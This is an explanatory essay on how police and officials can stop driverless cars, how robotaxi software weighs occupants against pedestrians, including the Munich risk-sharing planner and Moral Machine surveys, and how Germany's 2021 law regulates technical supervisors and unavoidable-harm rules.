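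But police still have plenty of lawful reasons to stop a Waymo, such as passing a school bus or entering a closed lane. A stop can be lawful even when the car has done nothing wrong, because courts accept an officer's reasonable mistake about the law. Adam Banner, writing in the ABA Journal, expects officers to make such mistakes with driverless cars.

Remote stops could make the problem worse, because an officer who does not have to chase a car has less reason to consider whether stopping it is worth the effort. Software might also choose which cars to stop. Joh, in *Automated Policing* (2018), notes that courts tend to defer to officers' split-second judgements and asks whether they should defer to automated ones. She expects police to use automated decisions first in neighbourhoods they already patrol heavily.

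Halting every car in an area to find one suspect would resemble a roadblock. Pearl explains that the Supreme Court has allowed brief sobriety checkpoints but rejected drug checkpoints in *Indianapolis v. Edmond* (2000). In *Edmond*, the Court also said that police could almost certainly use a suitably tailored roadblock to prevent an imminent terrorist attack, or to catch a dangerous criminal likely to flee by a particular route. A cordon around the Watertown gun battle might pass that test, but halting every robotaxi in Boston for ten hours probably would not.

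Pearl doubts that a state could avoid the problem by making owners of driverless cars agree in advance to any search. A robotaxi's owner is the company, so the company would be signing away its passengers' rights.

The company can also act without a police request. Mehta's *When Your Self-driving Cab Calls the Cops on You* describes a Waymo in the San Francisco Bay Area that in effect delivered two young passengers to the police. The Fourth Amendment restrains governments, so it would not normally cover a company acting on its own initiative. Passengers would have to rely on their contract and ordinary law, such as the law against false imprisonment.

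### Remote stopping of ordinary cars

Companies can already stop some cars that people drive. General Motors' OnStar service has offered stolen-vehicle slowdown since the 2009 model year. The owner reports the theft, and the police ask OnStar for help. Once officers have the car in sight and say conditions are safe, OnStar sends a signal that gradually cuts the engine's power. The driver can still steer and brake.

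This power is narrow. The owner has asked for the car back, an officer is watching the road, and the person stopped is probably the thief. A robotaxi company, however, could agree to a stop while an innocent passenger is inside. Stopping a robotaxi remotely should therefore require more than the owner's consent, and an officer should have the car in view unless waiting would endanger someone.

The American "kill switch" dispute concerns a different technology. Section 24220 of the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act of 2021 directs NHTSA to require technology in new passenger cars that detects impaired drivers. The system must passively monitor the person's driving, measure blood alcohol, or both, and be able to prevent or limit driving if it detects impairment. The law does not require a remote switch and gives the police no access to the system. NHTSA missed the November 2024 deadline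 for issuing the rule.

Critics are therefore wrong to call the system a switch for the police, but they have two better objections. The first is that it will make mistakes. If Americans made 500 million car trips a day and the system wrongly blocked one in 100,000 (both invented figures), it would strand 5,000 people a day, some of them fleeing danger or driving to a hospital. The second is that a later law could connect the system to an outside signal. That would take a new decision by Congress or a state, but the hardware would make it easier to carry out, much as driverless cars would make Goodall's lockdown easier.

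### A channel that others could use

A channel that lets officials stop cars is also a target for people who want to stop them for other reasons. Restore the Fourth (2023), a group that campaigns against government surveillance, warns that connected cars face the same dangers as other networked computers, including hacking. At a Senate hearing in February 2026, Senator Ed Markey questioned Waymo about its remote staff abroad. He later said that hostile actors might seize a site where such staff work and gain "driver-like control of thousands of vehicles", according to Tangermann (2026), in *It Turns Out That When Waymos Are Stumped, They Get Intervention*.

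Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, replied that remote staff only give guidance and that the car always does the driving. The company also checks the remote staff's criminal and driving records. Lars Moravy of Tesla said that the controls for moving, stopping and steering are in a central part of the car that nobody can reach from outside, and that Tesla pays hackers to look for weaknesses.

These replies address the fear that a stranger could steer the cars, but bad guidance can do harm too, as when a remote assistant's wrong answer led a Waymo to pass a stopped school bus. Tesla's staff can immobilise a Cybercab, so an outside message must be able to make the car stop, even if its own software does the braking. Stopping many cars also does damage, even without an attacker, as happened in San Francisco during the blackout.

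Markey's emphasis on foreign staff seems misplaced, because insiders in the United States can misuse a remote channel just as easily. In 2010 more than 100 customers of a car dealership in Austin found their cars disabled or their horns sounding. The dealership had fitted the cars with devices that could immobilise them if customers fell behind on their payments. Wired reported that police had arrested a laid-off employee, who allegedly got into the system through a colleague's account.

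Several limits would reduce the harm from a thief, a dishonest insider or an overeager government. The most useful is to let the remote channel stop a car but not steer it. Nobody could then use the car as a weapon from a distance, and the car's software would choose where to pull over. Officials also need to move cars that are in the way, but they can do that by manual override, which is harder to abuse on a large scale because somebody has to be at each car.

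A second limit is the number of cars one account can stop. If the cap were ten an hour, a stolen account would need 300 hours to stop a fleet of 3,000, and the company should notice long before then. Few officers would reach the cap, since even the line of Waymos at Sixth and Guadalupe in Austin had only four or five cars. Larger orders should need approval from someone at another agency. Geofencing messages can have looser rules, because keeping cars out of an area is less dangerous than stopping the ones inside, but they should expire so that mistakes don't last.

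Identity checks don't prevent a real officer from stopping a car for a bad reason, so somebody has to log who ordered each stop, when and why. *Deprogramming Bias* (2022) proposes using data from the vehicle as evidence of whether a traffic stop was a pretext. Police can already demand such data, but a passenger may not know that an official ordered the stop. The company should have to send the passenger the log entry within a day, unless a judge agrees to a delay.

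The log needs to include only the cars that somebody stopped, and it should not become a record of everyone's travel. *Putting the Blindfolds on Driverless Panopticons* (2024) argues that the Fourth Amendment limits cities' power to demand live location data from driverless cars, and that a city would have to justify the demand rigorously and take steps to anonymise the data.

A log also doesn't help a passenger during the stop. The car should announce through its speakers whether the police or the company stopped it, and remote staff should be able to tell the passenger whether they may get out.

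## How much weight a car should give its occupants: surveys, a motion planner and sleeping passengers

Passengers can ask remote staff why a car has stopped, but companies don't normally tell them how much weight the software gives their safety compared with that of people outside. Braking, swerving and carrying on put different people at risk, so the software's choice of path always implies a weight, even if no engineer set one.

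### The car people approve of and the car they would buy

For *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) asked Americans in six online surveys how a car should treat its passengers when somebody is bound to die. They ran the surveys between June and November 2015, and *Science* published the results in 2016. Participants came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and earned 25 cents each. The researchers excluded anyone who failed an easy question about the scenario, typically about one in ten.

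In the first survey, 182 people considered a car that could either kill ten pedestrians or sacrifice its one passenger, and 76% thought it more moral to sacrifice the passenger. When they rated how companies should program cars, from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise deaths), the median answer was 85. In the second survey, of 451 people, the number of pedestrians varied from one to 100. Approval of sacrificing the passenger was 23% when it would save a single pedestrian, and rose with the number saved.

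People were less willing to buy a car that would sacrifice its passengers to save more lives than to call the sacrifice moral. In the third survey, 259 people imagined riding with someone else, such as a family member. They still generally rated the sacrifice as moral, but their median likelihood of buying a car that minimised deaths was 19 out of 100, against 50 for a car that protected its passengers. In the fourth survey, 267 people divided 100 points among several ways of programming a car. A car that would kill its passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a car for others to have, but only 33 as a car to buy.

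Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated but each person gains by not cooperating. Each person is safest in a car that protects its occupants while everybody else rides in cars that minimise deaths. If both kinds are on sale, few people will choose the cars that minimise deaths, although most consider them more moral.

The last two surveys suggest that people would resist a law requiring every car to minimise deaths. Among 376 people, average support for enforcing the sacrifice by law was below the midpoint of the scale in every scenario, though they were more willing to impose it on software than on human drivers. Among 393 others, the median likelihood of considering buying a driverless car was 59 without such a law and 21 with it.

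The researchers therefore warn that the law could cause more deaths than it prevents by delaying the use of safer cars. Suppose, with invented numbers, that driverless cars would prevent 5,000 deaths a year and a law on self-sacrifice would prevent another 50. If the law delayed the cars by one year, it would take a century to prevent as many deaths as the cars would have prevented in that year. This argument assumes that the law really would cause a delay, though, and the participants were answering questions about a product that nobody could yet buy. Bonnefon and colleagues themselves say the gap might not persist.

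Robotaxi passengers don't buy the car, so the company decides how much weight its whole fleet gives them. It has a reason to favour them over pedestrians because they are its customers. But it is also held responsible for injuries to pedestrians, and it can lose its permits, as Cruise did. It probably has less incentive than a car owner to protect passengers regardless of the harm to others.

### Forty million decisions

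Awad, Dsouza and colleagues posed similar dilemmas to many more people in *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018). Their website opened in June 2016 and collected 39.61 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. They put the number of participants at over 2.3 million.

In a typical dilemma, a car's brakes fail as it approaches a crossing. It will kill the people crossing if it stays on course, or its passengers if it swerves. Users clicked on the outcome they preferred. Each session had 13 dilemmas, one of them entirely random. The other 12 tested preferences about sex, age, fitness, social status, species and the number of lives. The software also randomly varied whether the car had to swerve to spare a group, whether one group was in the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally.

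Because so much varied at random, the researchers could isolate the effect of each attribute by comparing how often users spared characters with and without it, averaging over everything else. Users spared younger characters 49 percentage points more often than older ones. Their other strong preferences were for humans over pets and for more lives over fewer. The preference for the young conflicts with official guidance in Germany, where an ethics commission ruled out distinctions by age in 2017.

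Users had a weak preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers, about equally strong in all three groups of countries the researchers identified (Western, Eastern and Southern). This seems to contradict the 23% in the earlier survey, since slightly more than half of people should then have chosen to save one pedestrian over one passenger. One explanation is that the car in the earlier survey had to swerve to sacrifice its passenger, and people may dislike causing a death by intervening. The Moral Machine varied which group would die if the car did nothing, so this reluctance should have largely cancelled out.

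Neither result supports giving passengers much extra weight. But the Moral Machine's users chose to take part, and Awad and colleagues describe them as close to the tech-savvy, internet-connected people who might adopt driverless cars early. The users also judged as observers, and answers to the buying questions suggest that some people would judge differently as passengers.

### Rare cases and certain outcomes

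Many critics object that such dilemmas hardly ever happen. Bonnefon and colleagues reply that even unlikely events will occur once there are millions of cars, and that programmers need a rule for them in any case. Awad and colleagues add that nobody knows how rare the dilemmas are, because human drivers who die can't report having faced one and survivors may not have noticed.

The replies show that the rule deserves some thought, but not that it deserves much of an engineer's time compared with detecting people in smoke or yielding to a fire engine. *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* used such dilemmas itself, but concedes that they largely exaggerate the choices cars will face. It recommends studying everyday choices, such as how assertively a car should drive in heavy traffic, or how fast it should go when a passenger is seriously ill.

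The other main objection is that the dilemmas assume certainty. The Moral Machine's users knew exactly who would die, which Awad and colleagues call technologically unrealistic but say was needed to keep the project manageable. A real car has only estimates, such as a 2% risk to one person and a 10% risk to another. People who would sacrifice one passenger to save ten pedestrians haven't said how much extra risk a passenger should bear to make one pedestrian slightly safer.

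Answers can also depend on how the researchers ask. In *Trolleys, crashes, and perception*, Tolmeijer, Arpatzoglou and colleagues (2023) gave participants eight dilemmas with more realistic drawings and the option of having no preference. Participants saw the scene as a driver, a pedestrian or an observer, and some had only 15 seconds to answer. These changes altered the results, so Tolmeijer and colleagues question how far earlier findings generalise. They don't expect people to agree on the right choice, so they recommend asking which behaviour people would find unacceptable.

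They also cite an earlier survey in which people preferred a car to stay in its lane and make an emergency stop, whether or not this gave the best outcome. Such a stop resembles the minimal risk condition and is likewise a problem when an ambulance crew needs the car to keep moving.

Even a perfect survey would only record opinions. *Machine Ethics* makes this point by analogy with schools, where parents would be indignant if a government taught children to imitate the majority. It also repeats the complaint that designers should ask how to avoid killing people rather than whom to kill.

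In *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, the philosopher Geoff Keeling (2019) rejects four arguments that trolley problems are irrelevant to the subject, including one he calls the "Not Going to Happen Argument". Trolley problems are named after a thought experiment in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody diverts it towards one person.

Extreme cases can show that a principle is bad. If a company says that its cars protect passengers whatever the consequences, the rule taken literally would have a car kill ten pedestrians to spare its passenger a 1% chance of a broken wrist. The company can see from this example that the rule needs a limit, even if no such crash ever happens. The dilemmas can't show where to set that limit, though, because that requires comparing risks of different sizes.

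Newer research has moved towards ordinary traffic. *A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) proposes judging a car's planned paths by how well they fit human reasons. *Goodness behind a wheel* tests moral judgement in realistic traffic simulations that include the agent, the deed and its consequences. It also discusses proposals to combine the public's intuitions with expert judgement. Combining them seems better than relying on either alone, because experts can spot inconsistent answers but have no special authority over how much risk pedestrians should accept.

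### A planner that shares out risk

In *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp of the Technical University of Munich describe a planner that works directly with probabilities. Their code is public.

The planner generates many possible paths and calculates the risk that each one creates for every road user it has detected. It sorts the paths into four levels of validity, assigns a penalty to each path in the highest level that contains any, and follows the path with the lowest penalty. It repeats this process at every time step.

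Risk here means the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. A neural network predicts the most likely path of every other road user and surrounds it with a bell curve of less likely positions. From these predictions, the planner calculates the chance that the car and the other road user will occupy the same space.

The harm depends mostly on how suddenly the collision would change a person's speed. For road user A in a collision with B:

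Δv<sub>A</sub> = m<sub>B</sub>/(m<sub>A</sub> + m<sub>B</sub>) × √(v<sub>A</sub><sup>2</sup> + v<sub>B</sub><sup>2</sup> − 2v<sub>A</sub>v<sub>B</sub> cos α)

H = 1/(1 + e<sup>c<sub>0</sub> − c<sub>1</sub>Δv − c<sub>area</sub></sup>)

Here m is mass, v is speed, α is the angle of the collision and H is the probability of a serious injury. The researchers estimated the c values from American crash records, separately for people in vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists. The value of c<sub>area</sub> depends on which part of the vehicle takes the impact.

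Suppose a 2,000 kg car travelling at 10 metres per second (22 mph) hits a stationary 80 kg pedestrian. The pedestrian's speed changes by 9.6 metres per second and the car's by 0.4. The occupants would barely feel a collision that could kill the pedestrian. The formula therefore assigns most of the harm to the pedestrian without any special rule favouring pedestrians. The model ignores age, sex and damage to property.

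The planner next checks possible paths against a maximum acceptable risk. If overtaking a group of cyclists would exceed this limit, the car stays behind them. It may choose a path over the limit only if no better one exists. The limit can't be zero, because driving always carries some risk of a collision, so the car would never move.

The planner scores valid paths on a combination of risk, comfort and progress towards the destination. If no path is valid, it considers only risk. The risk score is based on four principles.

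| Principle | Effect on a path's cost |
|---|---|
| Bayes | Adds the average risk across all road users |
| Equality | Adds the average difference in risk between each pair of road users |
| Maximin | Adds the greatest harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power of 1 or more to reduce its influence |
| Responsibility | Subtracts part of the risk to people who created the danger |

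Each principle corrects a weakness in another. The Bayes principle alone would allow a high risk to one cyclist if that lowered the total risk. Equality alone would allow a path that was equally dangerous for everyone. Maximin alone would give an unlikely accident as much weight as a likely one, because it ignores probability.

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the ethical planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, some recorded on real roads and some designed to be dangerous. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard one, which ignored risk. They focused on the 100 highest risks for each group of road users, since most of the others were close to zero. The car's own risk was similar under the ethical and selfish planners, but the risk to others, especially pedestrians and cyclists, was much lower under the ethical one.

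This suggests that the social dilemma may be milder than it looks in the surveys, which asked people to accept certain death for the sake of strangers. The planner added a small risk for the car's occupants and reduced the risk to others by more than that. A passenger might well agree to that.

The ethical and selfish planners did similar total harm to other road users in the simulated accidents, even though their calculated risks differed. The researchers attribute this mismatch to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of accidents. They left the responsibility principle out of the test because the simulated road users didn't react to the car. The equal weights they gave the principles were only an example, and they want the public to help settle the real ones.

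The planner accounts for uncertainty about where other road users will go, but not about whether the car has detected them correctly. Cruise's software located a pedestrian beside the car when she was in front of it, and fair weights would not have corrected that error. A follow-up, *Ethical Decision-making for Autonomous Driving based on LSTM Trajectory Prediction Network* (2023), tries to improve the planner's path predictions, but those also depend on correct detection.

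### Braking or swerving

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how much the weight given to the occupant matters. A pedestrian steps into the road, and the car can brake or swerve. If it brakes, it may still hit the pedestrian, and it may be hit by the car behind. If it swerves, it will probably miss the pedestrian but may hit a parked van.

| | Risk of injury to the occupant | Risk of injury to the pedestrian | Total |
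|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Swerve | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.06 |

With equal weights the car swerves, because swerving halves the total risk. If the occupant counts w times as much as the pedestrian, the weighted risk is 0.02w + 0.10 for braking and 0.05w + 0.01 for swerving. The two are equal when w is 3. Above that, the car brakes, which raises the pedestrian's risk by 0.09 to lower the occupant's by 0.03.

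A small bonus for the occupant would not change the choice here. Equal weights seem right, because pedestrians gain nothing from the trip and never agreed to the risk. A bonus could be defended because passengers are in the company's care and can't steer, but an occupant weight above 3 is hard to justify to people who are also pedestrians.

The weight also determines how large a perception error must be to reverse the choice. The table below gives this error for the pedestrian's estimated risk under braking (the true value is 0.10).

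| Weight on the occupant | Cost of braking | Cost of swerving | Choice | Error that reverses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.120 | 0.060 | Swerve | 60% too low |
| 2 | 0.140 | 0.110 | Swerve | 30% too low |
| 2.9 | 0.158 | 0.155 | Swerve | 3% too low |
| 3.1 | 0.162 | 0.165 | Brake | 3% too high |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.260 | Brake | 60% too high |

At a weight of 2.9, the car would brake rather than swerve if the software estimated the pedestrian's risk at 0.096 instead of 0.10. A small error in the pedestrian's estimated walking speed might be enough to cause that difference.

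With equal weights, the planner's choice switches only where the options' total risks are equal, so a small error can't add much risk. With a weight near 3, it switches where the options score equally but braking carries twice the total risk, so a 3% error can double the risk. This is one way a protective choice becomes irrational, and the best protection is to set the weights close to the harm people care about.

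A planner that starts afresh at each step might also waver near the threshold. Because its estimates fluctuate, it might begin to swerve, then brake, then swerve again, which could be worse than either choice. Engineers could prevent this by making the software keep to its path unless another becomes clearly better, but the margin should be small enough that the car can still respond to real changes on the road.

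The Munich planner also has an equality principle, which favours swerving because the gap between the two people's risks is then 0.04 instead of 0.08. Its maximin principle ignores how likely a collision is, so it favours neither path if both could hit the pedestrian at the same speed.

Responsibility works in the other direction. If the pedestrian had stepped out illegally, the planner would subtract part of their risk from the average. Subtracting two thirds has the same effect as counting the occupant three times. If only the Bayes and responsibility principles applied, a larger discount would therefore make the car brake. If the equality principle were added at the same weight, no discount would be large enough to do so.

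The maximum acceptable risk is a simpler safeguard. If it were 0.08 per person, braking would be ruled out because it exposes the pedestrian to a risk of 0.10, and the car would swerve whatever weight it gave its occupant. A regulator could inspect such a limit more easily than a set of weights, but somebody would have to choose the number, which Geisslinger and colleagues leave open.

### What the cost function leaves out

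A planner like this compares only collision risks, because those are the only ones it has numbers for. A patient waiting for an ambulance isn't about to collide with anything, so blocking the ambulance adds nothing to the calculation except the delay to the car's own trip.

Suppose a driverless car is in front of an ambulance. Its collision risk is 0.0001 if it stops and 0.0005 if it mounts the kerb to make room. The planner stops the car because stopping is five times safer by its measure.

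Suppose that one ambulance patient in 20 loses five percentage points of their chance of survival for every minute of delay. The average loss across all patients is 0.0025 a minute, or 0.005 for a two-minute blockage. If the software counted that loss, the expected harm from stopping would be 0.0051, about ten times that from pulling over. Pulling over would be better if the chance of blocking the ambulance were more than 8%.

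These numbers are also invented, but they illustrate how large an error of omission can be. Adjusting the weights of occupants, pedestrians or anything else would not correct it while the patient's delay has a weight of zero.

Adding the cost isn't enough, because the software also has to work out which movement would clear the road. Waymo says its car on Nueces Street in Austin reacted to an ambulance by stopping halfway through a U-turn. Where the software can't work out the right movement, remote staff or an official has to supply that information.

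There is a similar gap with fire hoses. In October 2025 a Waymo entered a fire scene in Austin, backed over a hose line and got stuck when the line filled with pressurised water, a fire department official told the city council, according to The Austin Chronicle. Waymo hasn't published how its planner weighs possible manoeuvres, so outsiders can't say why the car did this. But the Munich model, which leaves out property damage, would penalise it only slightly. That omission is sensible for a bumper but a mistake for a hose that a crew inside a burning building depends on.

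The responsibility principle could also go wrong at a fire. The planner works out which areas each road user can legally reach and discounts the risk to people outside theirs. A firefighter standing in a traffic lane is outside the area where a pedestrian should be, so unless the software recognised the emergency, it would treat the firefighter as partly to blame and protect them less than someone on the pavement. Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge that software may also be unable to tell a careless pedestrian from one running for their life.

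### Riders who don't wake up

Robotaxi companies also have staff rules that protect passengers. When a rider doesn't respond at the end of a trip, remote staff talk through the car's speakers and check the interior cameras. If the rider still doesn't respond, company rules often require staff to call 911. Austin had 99 such calls in Waymo's first nine months there, Roger Patterson of the county's ambulance service told the Los Angeles Times. About 3% of these calls end with a trip to hospital.

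Emergency calls about sleeping passengers have been a nuisance for years. San Francisco agencies complained to the state about three dispatches to sleeping Cruise passengers since December 2022, according to Popular Science's *San Francisco is pushing back against the rise of robotaxis*. Austin officials said San Francisco had 250 such incidents in 2025, but San Francisco would not give a figure.

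If the remote assistant can't tell whether the passenger is breathing, Austin's dispatchers treat the call as a possible heart attack. Each call brings at least four vehicles and eleven emergency workers, according to a Witherite Law Group press release republished by Film Television Auditions. The firm's founder campaigns against Waymo's expansion, so the figure deserves some caution, but sending several crews to a suspected cardiac arrest is normal.

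The rule's value depends on what share of the 3% would have died without quick help, a figure nobody has published. The most a call should cost is 3% times that share times the value of preventing a death, which the US Department of Transportation puts at about $13 million.

| Hospital cases in which the call saves a life | Calls for each life saved | Most that a call should cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 333 | $39,000 |
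| 1 in 100 | 3,333 | $3,900 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 33,333 | $390 |

If eleven people spend 20 minutes on a call and each person's time is worth $120 an hour, the labour costs $440. The hourly rate is an invented figure. Vehicles and dispatch might bring the total to $1,000. On those figures, the full response is worth sending if it saves a life in more than about one in 390 hospital cases.

The larger harm is to other patients. Suppose one call in ten delays another ambulance by two minutes, and each minute of delay loses 0.0025 of a life on average, as in the earlier example. Each call then loses an average of 0.0005 of a life, valued at $6,500. This raises the total cost per call to $7,500, so the response is worth sending only if it saves a life in more than about one hospital case in 52. That may or may not be true for people who fall asleep in taxis late at night. The 3% is also uncertain.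 Applied to Austin's 99 calls, it means only three people, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 1% to above 8%.

So it is probably reasonable to call for help, but less clearly reasonable to send a full cardiac response every time. Patterson doesn't want to commit so many crews either, and told the council that most of these people need no further treatment.

Delay can also waste a cardiac response, which makes sense only if somebody calls within the first few minutes. Firefighters in Los Angeles woke Ditto Kasendar nearly an hour after his six-minute trip had ended. A remote assistant had tried repeatedly to rouse him before calling 911. If his heart had stopped when the car did, the crew would have come far too late. After 50 minutes, a single crew would do almost as much good for most riders as a cardiac response.

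Companies could find out sooner whether an unresponsive passenger is asleep or ill. As soon as a passenger failed to respond, the car could sound an alarm and turn up the lights while staff checked the camera for breathing. If they couldn't see any, they would call 911 at once. If the passenger was clearly breathing normally, the company could send its own worker to knock on the window, and call an ambulance if the passenger didn't wake. The companies already pay gig workers to shut doors that passengers leave open, so they have people to send.

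This would have risks, because someone who has taken an overdose or had a stroke may still be breathing. If the check had recognised nine in ten of Austin's 96 or so sleepers, the calls would have fallen from 99 to about 13. If it had also wrongly reassured staff about one sick passenger in ten, it would have delayed help for an average of 0.3 people in nine months, until the company's worker reached them. That would be worthwhile if the worker arrived in 15 minutes, but not if the worker took an hour.

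Remote monitoring can catch real emergencies. In December 2025 a woman on her way to hospital gave birth in a Waymo in San Francisco. The car had detected "unusual activity", and a remote assistant called to check on her and then contacted 911.

The company has little reason to improve the check, because a 911 call costs it almost nothing. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, told the Los Angeles Times that local governments are "massively subsidizing" automated driving. The passenger has no reason to object either. Kasendar paid nothing beyond his $8 fare and said the episode made him more likely to use Waymo. This is the same social dilemma, except that the loss to others is ambulance crews' time rather than pedestrians' lives.

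Charging the company for every unnecessary call would give it a reason to leave an unresponsive passenger alone for longer, which could kill someone who is ill. A city or state could instead charge only when staff had skipped the breathing check or waited too long to call, so a company that checked promptly and was still unsure could call an ambulance without being charged.

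## Germany's 2021 law: a person who can switch the car off and a rule for unavoidable harm

The Munich researchers wanted the public to help choose their planner's weights. German lawmakers had already made part of that choice in a law that also requires a human who can switch a driverless car off. The law took effect on 28 July 2021, according to *Sondernewsletter Autonomes Fahren*, a newsletter from the law firm Luther. Its rules are in sections 1d to 1l of the Road Traffic Act (Bundesministerium der Justiz, *Straßenverkehrsgesetz*, 1909) and in an implementing ordinance (Bundesministerium der Justiz, *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung*, 2022).

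### The technical supervisor

Every driverless car in Germany must have a technical supervisor (*Technische Aufsicht*), a natural person, not a company, who can deactivate the car and approve manoeuvres it proposes. The supervisor doesn't have to watch the car constantly. The car's keeper, normally the company that runs it, appoints the supervisor.

The supervisor needs a driving licence for the car's class of vehicle, training from its manufacturer, and a degree or state technician's certificate in mechanical, automotive, electrical or aerospace engineering. Anyone with more than three penalty points on the driving register is ineligible. The supervisor may delegate work to helpers with at least three years' experience in transport or the motor trade. The manufacturer must retrain the helpers every year and test them on simulated breakdowns.

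In Austin, a remote assistant misjudged whether a school bus on East Oltorf Street had its signals on. An engineering degree would not have helped much with that judgment. The helpers' yearly test is more relevant to the work, and it would make sense to require it of supervisors too.

The law does not set a number of cars per supervisor, but the keeper has to show that somebody can deactivate the cars and approve manoeuvres at any time. The authority must withdraw its approval if this is no longer assured. On a strict reading, a company could lose its approval over a queue like the one in the San Francisco blackout.

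The keeper is liable for injuries the car causes even if nobody was at fault, up to €10 million, double the usual limit. The supervisor is liable only for a negligent or deliberate breach of duty. Unlike a human driver, the supervisor is not presumed to be at fault, according to *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a paper by the German parliament's research service. This makes it harder for an injured person to claim against the supervisor than against the keeper.

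### What the car does while it waits

If a car could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it must stop in a minimal risk condition, propose a manoeuvre and send the supervisor enough data to judge the proposal. The government's example was driving on the wrong side of the road to pass a crashed vehicle. If the car is stuck for some other reason, the supervisor can specify a manoeuvre, which the car then carries out itself.

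The car must also stop if it develops a fault that affects its driving, loses its radio link, detects an intruder on that link or reaches the edge of its approved area. The supervisor or anyone inside can make it stop too. The supervisor must then contact the passengers immediately.

The car has to check any manoeuvre the supervisor specifies and reject it if it would endanger anyone. This helps protect against mistaken or malicious orders, but it also means that a supervisor can't overrule software that is wrong about the danger. If the software misidentified steam as an obstacle, the car could fail to move out of a fire engine's way, and somebody would have to drive it away.

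Before a stopped car may continue, the supervisor must find out why it stopped and record the cause. If the cause was a defect, a person must drive the car until it has been repaired. The ordinance makes a sensible exception for a stopped car that endangers or holds up traffic, which must be removed from the road at once and investigated afterwards. It doesn't define "at once" in minutes or specify who should remove the car.

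The Bundesrat, which represents Germany's state governments, worried that the draft law seemed to oblige supervisors to approve some movement whenever a stopped car proposed one, even though staying put might be the only safe option. It added that staying put should also be a deliberate decision, because the stopped car might itself be a hazard. The federal government passed these comments to parliament (Bundesregierung, 2021). The final text requires supervisors to assess a manoeuvre and approve it only if it doesn't endanger road safety.

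These rules might not have prevented the Cruise dragging. German law defines the minimal risk condition as a stop at the safest possible place, with regard for occupants, other road users and third parties. The Cruise car was looking for such a place when it dragged the woman. The ordinance forbids a car without conventional controls to leave the minimal risk condition unless the supervisor initiates it, but this rule arguably doesn't apply until the car has found its final stopping place.

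### What police and firefighters can order directly

| What the official wants | How it works under the German rules |
|---|---|
| The car to obey a police hand signal | Direct: the car must recognise police signs and instructions and take them into account |
| The car to make way for a siren | Direct: the car must recognise emergency vehicles and respond with a suitable manoeuvre |
| To shut down a crashed car | Direct, using means that the manufacturer builds in |
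| The car to break a traffic rule to get out of the way | The supervisor approves the manoeuvre |
| To restart a stopped car that has no conventional controls | Only the supervisor can initiate this |
| To drive the car away | The car must have manual controls, but the ordinance sets no procedure for giving officials access |

The Bundesrat wanted the Act itself to guarantee that cars obey police officers and immediately clear the road for vehicles using blue lights and sirens, but the Act has no such clause. Cars must follow the traffic rules that apply to drivers, which include both duties, but the ordinance's own wording is softer than the Bundesrat wanted. A car could arguably take an officer's signal "into account" and still do something else.

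The ordinance also mentions only police officers' signals. A firefighter who waves a car away from a hose is in a weaker position than one who arrives with the siren on, although the firefighter on foot may know better where the car should go.

The shutdown provision for emergency crews may be the most useful. It describes a way to disable the software safely and visibly after an accident, so that only a person can operate the car, and it requires somebody to keep crews informed of how to do it. But it appears in a list of possible safety measures, so it is unclear whether every car must have such a shutdown. It also concerns cars that have been in an accident, so it may not apply to a car that is blocking an ambulance but hasn't hit anything.

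Occupants must be able to deactivate the car, so an officer could perhaps get in and use their control instead. That would keep the car still but would not let the officer move it.

Germany is stricter than the United States about manual controls. A car must have controls that let a person drive it. If they work only at walking pace, the person may use a remote control from outside the car, up to six metres away. Controls that work at higher speeds require a driver's seat. The Cybercab's joystick might meet the rule for walking-pace controls. But a car with an EU type approval instead of a German permit follows the EU's technical requirements.

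The ordinance has no equivalent of California's area orders or its 30-second limit for answering officials. But the KBA, the federal motor transport authority, can act quickly against a whole fleet. It can suspend a vehicle's permit while it investigates, and a company that contests a revocation must keep its cars off the road in the meantime. The KBA must revoke the permit if it can't rule out a danger to life or limb. No car could meet that standard if the KBA applied it literally.

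Companies must also record commands sent to the car, interventions by the supervisor and the times someone switched the software on or off. People with a claim after an accident can demand the relevant data, so an injured passenger would not have to rely entirely on the company's account of a disputed takeover.

### The rule for unavoidable harm

Section 1e requires every driverless car to have an accident-avoidance system that meets three conditions:

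- It must be designed to avoid and reduce harm.
- If harm is unavoidable and the car can only choose what to harm, it must consider the importance of each interest at stake, with human life first.
- If it can't avoid endangering one human life or another, it must not weigh them by personal characteristics.

Under the first two conditions, a car should hit a parked van rather than a pedestrian, or a dog rather than a child. Under the third, it may not spare a child over a pensioner because of their ages.

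These ideas come largely from an ethics commission that the transport minister appointed in 2016. Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, chaired it. The commission's June 2017 report contains 20 rules. They put human life above animals and property and forbid distinctions between people by age, sex, or physical or mental condition. They also forbid offsetting victims against one another, though general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. Under the rules, people who take part in creating the risks of mobility must not sacrifice people who do not.

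The ban on offsetting reflects a German constitutional tradition. In 2006 the Constitutional Court struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner with innocent passengers on board, partly because the state would have treated them as mere objects. The commission thought true dilemmas between one life and another depend too much on the situation for anyone to program an ethically unquestionable answer.

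The Act includes the commission's ban on weighing lives by personal characteristics, but not its other rules about lives. It doesn't settle whether a car may endanger one person to save five. It also doesn't settle whether a car may favour its occupants, because being in the car is arguably a location, not a personal characteristic.

The ordinance addresses half of that second question. If a car can save its occupants' lives only by endangering the lives of people outside, it must not rank protecting those people below protecting its occupants. The ordinance does not forbid a car from ranking its occupants lower.

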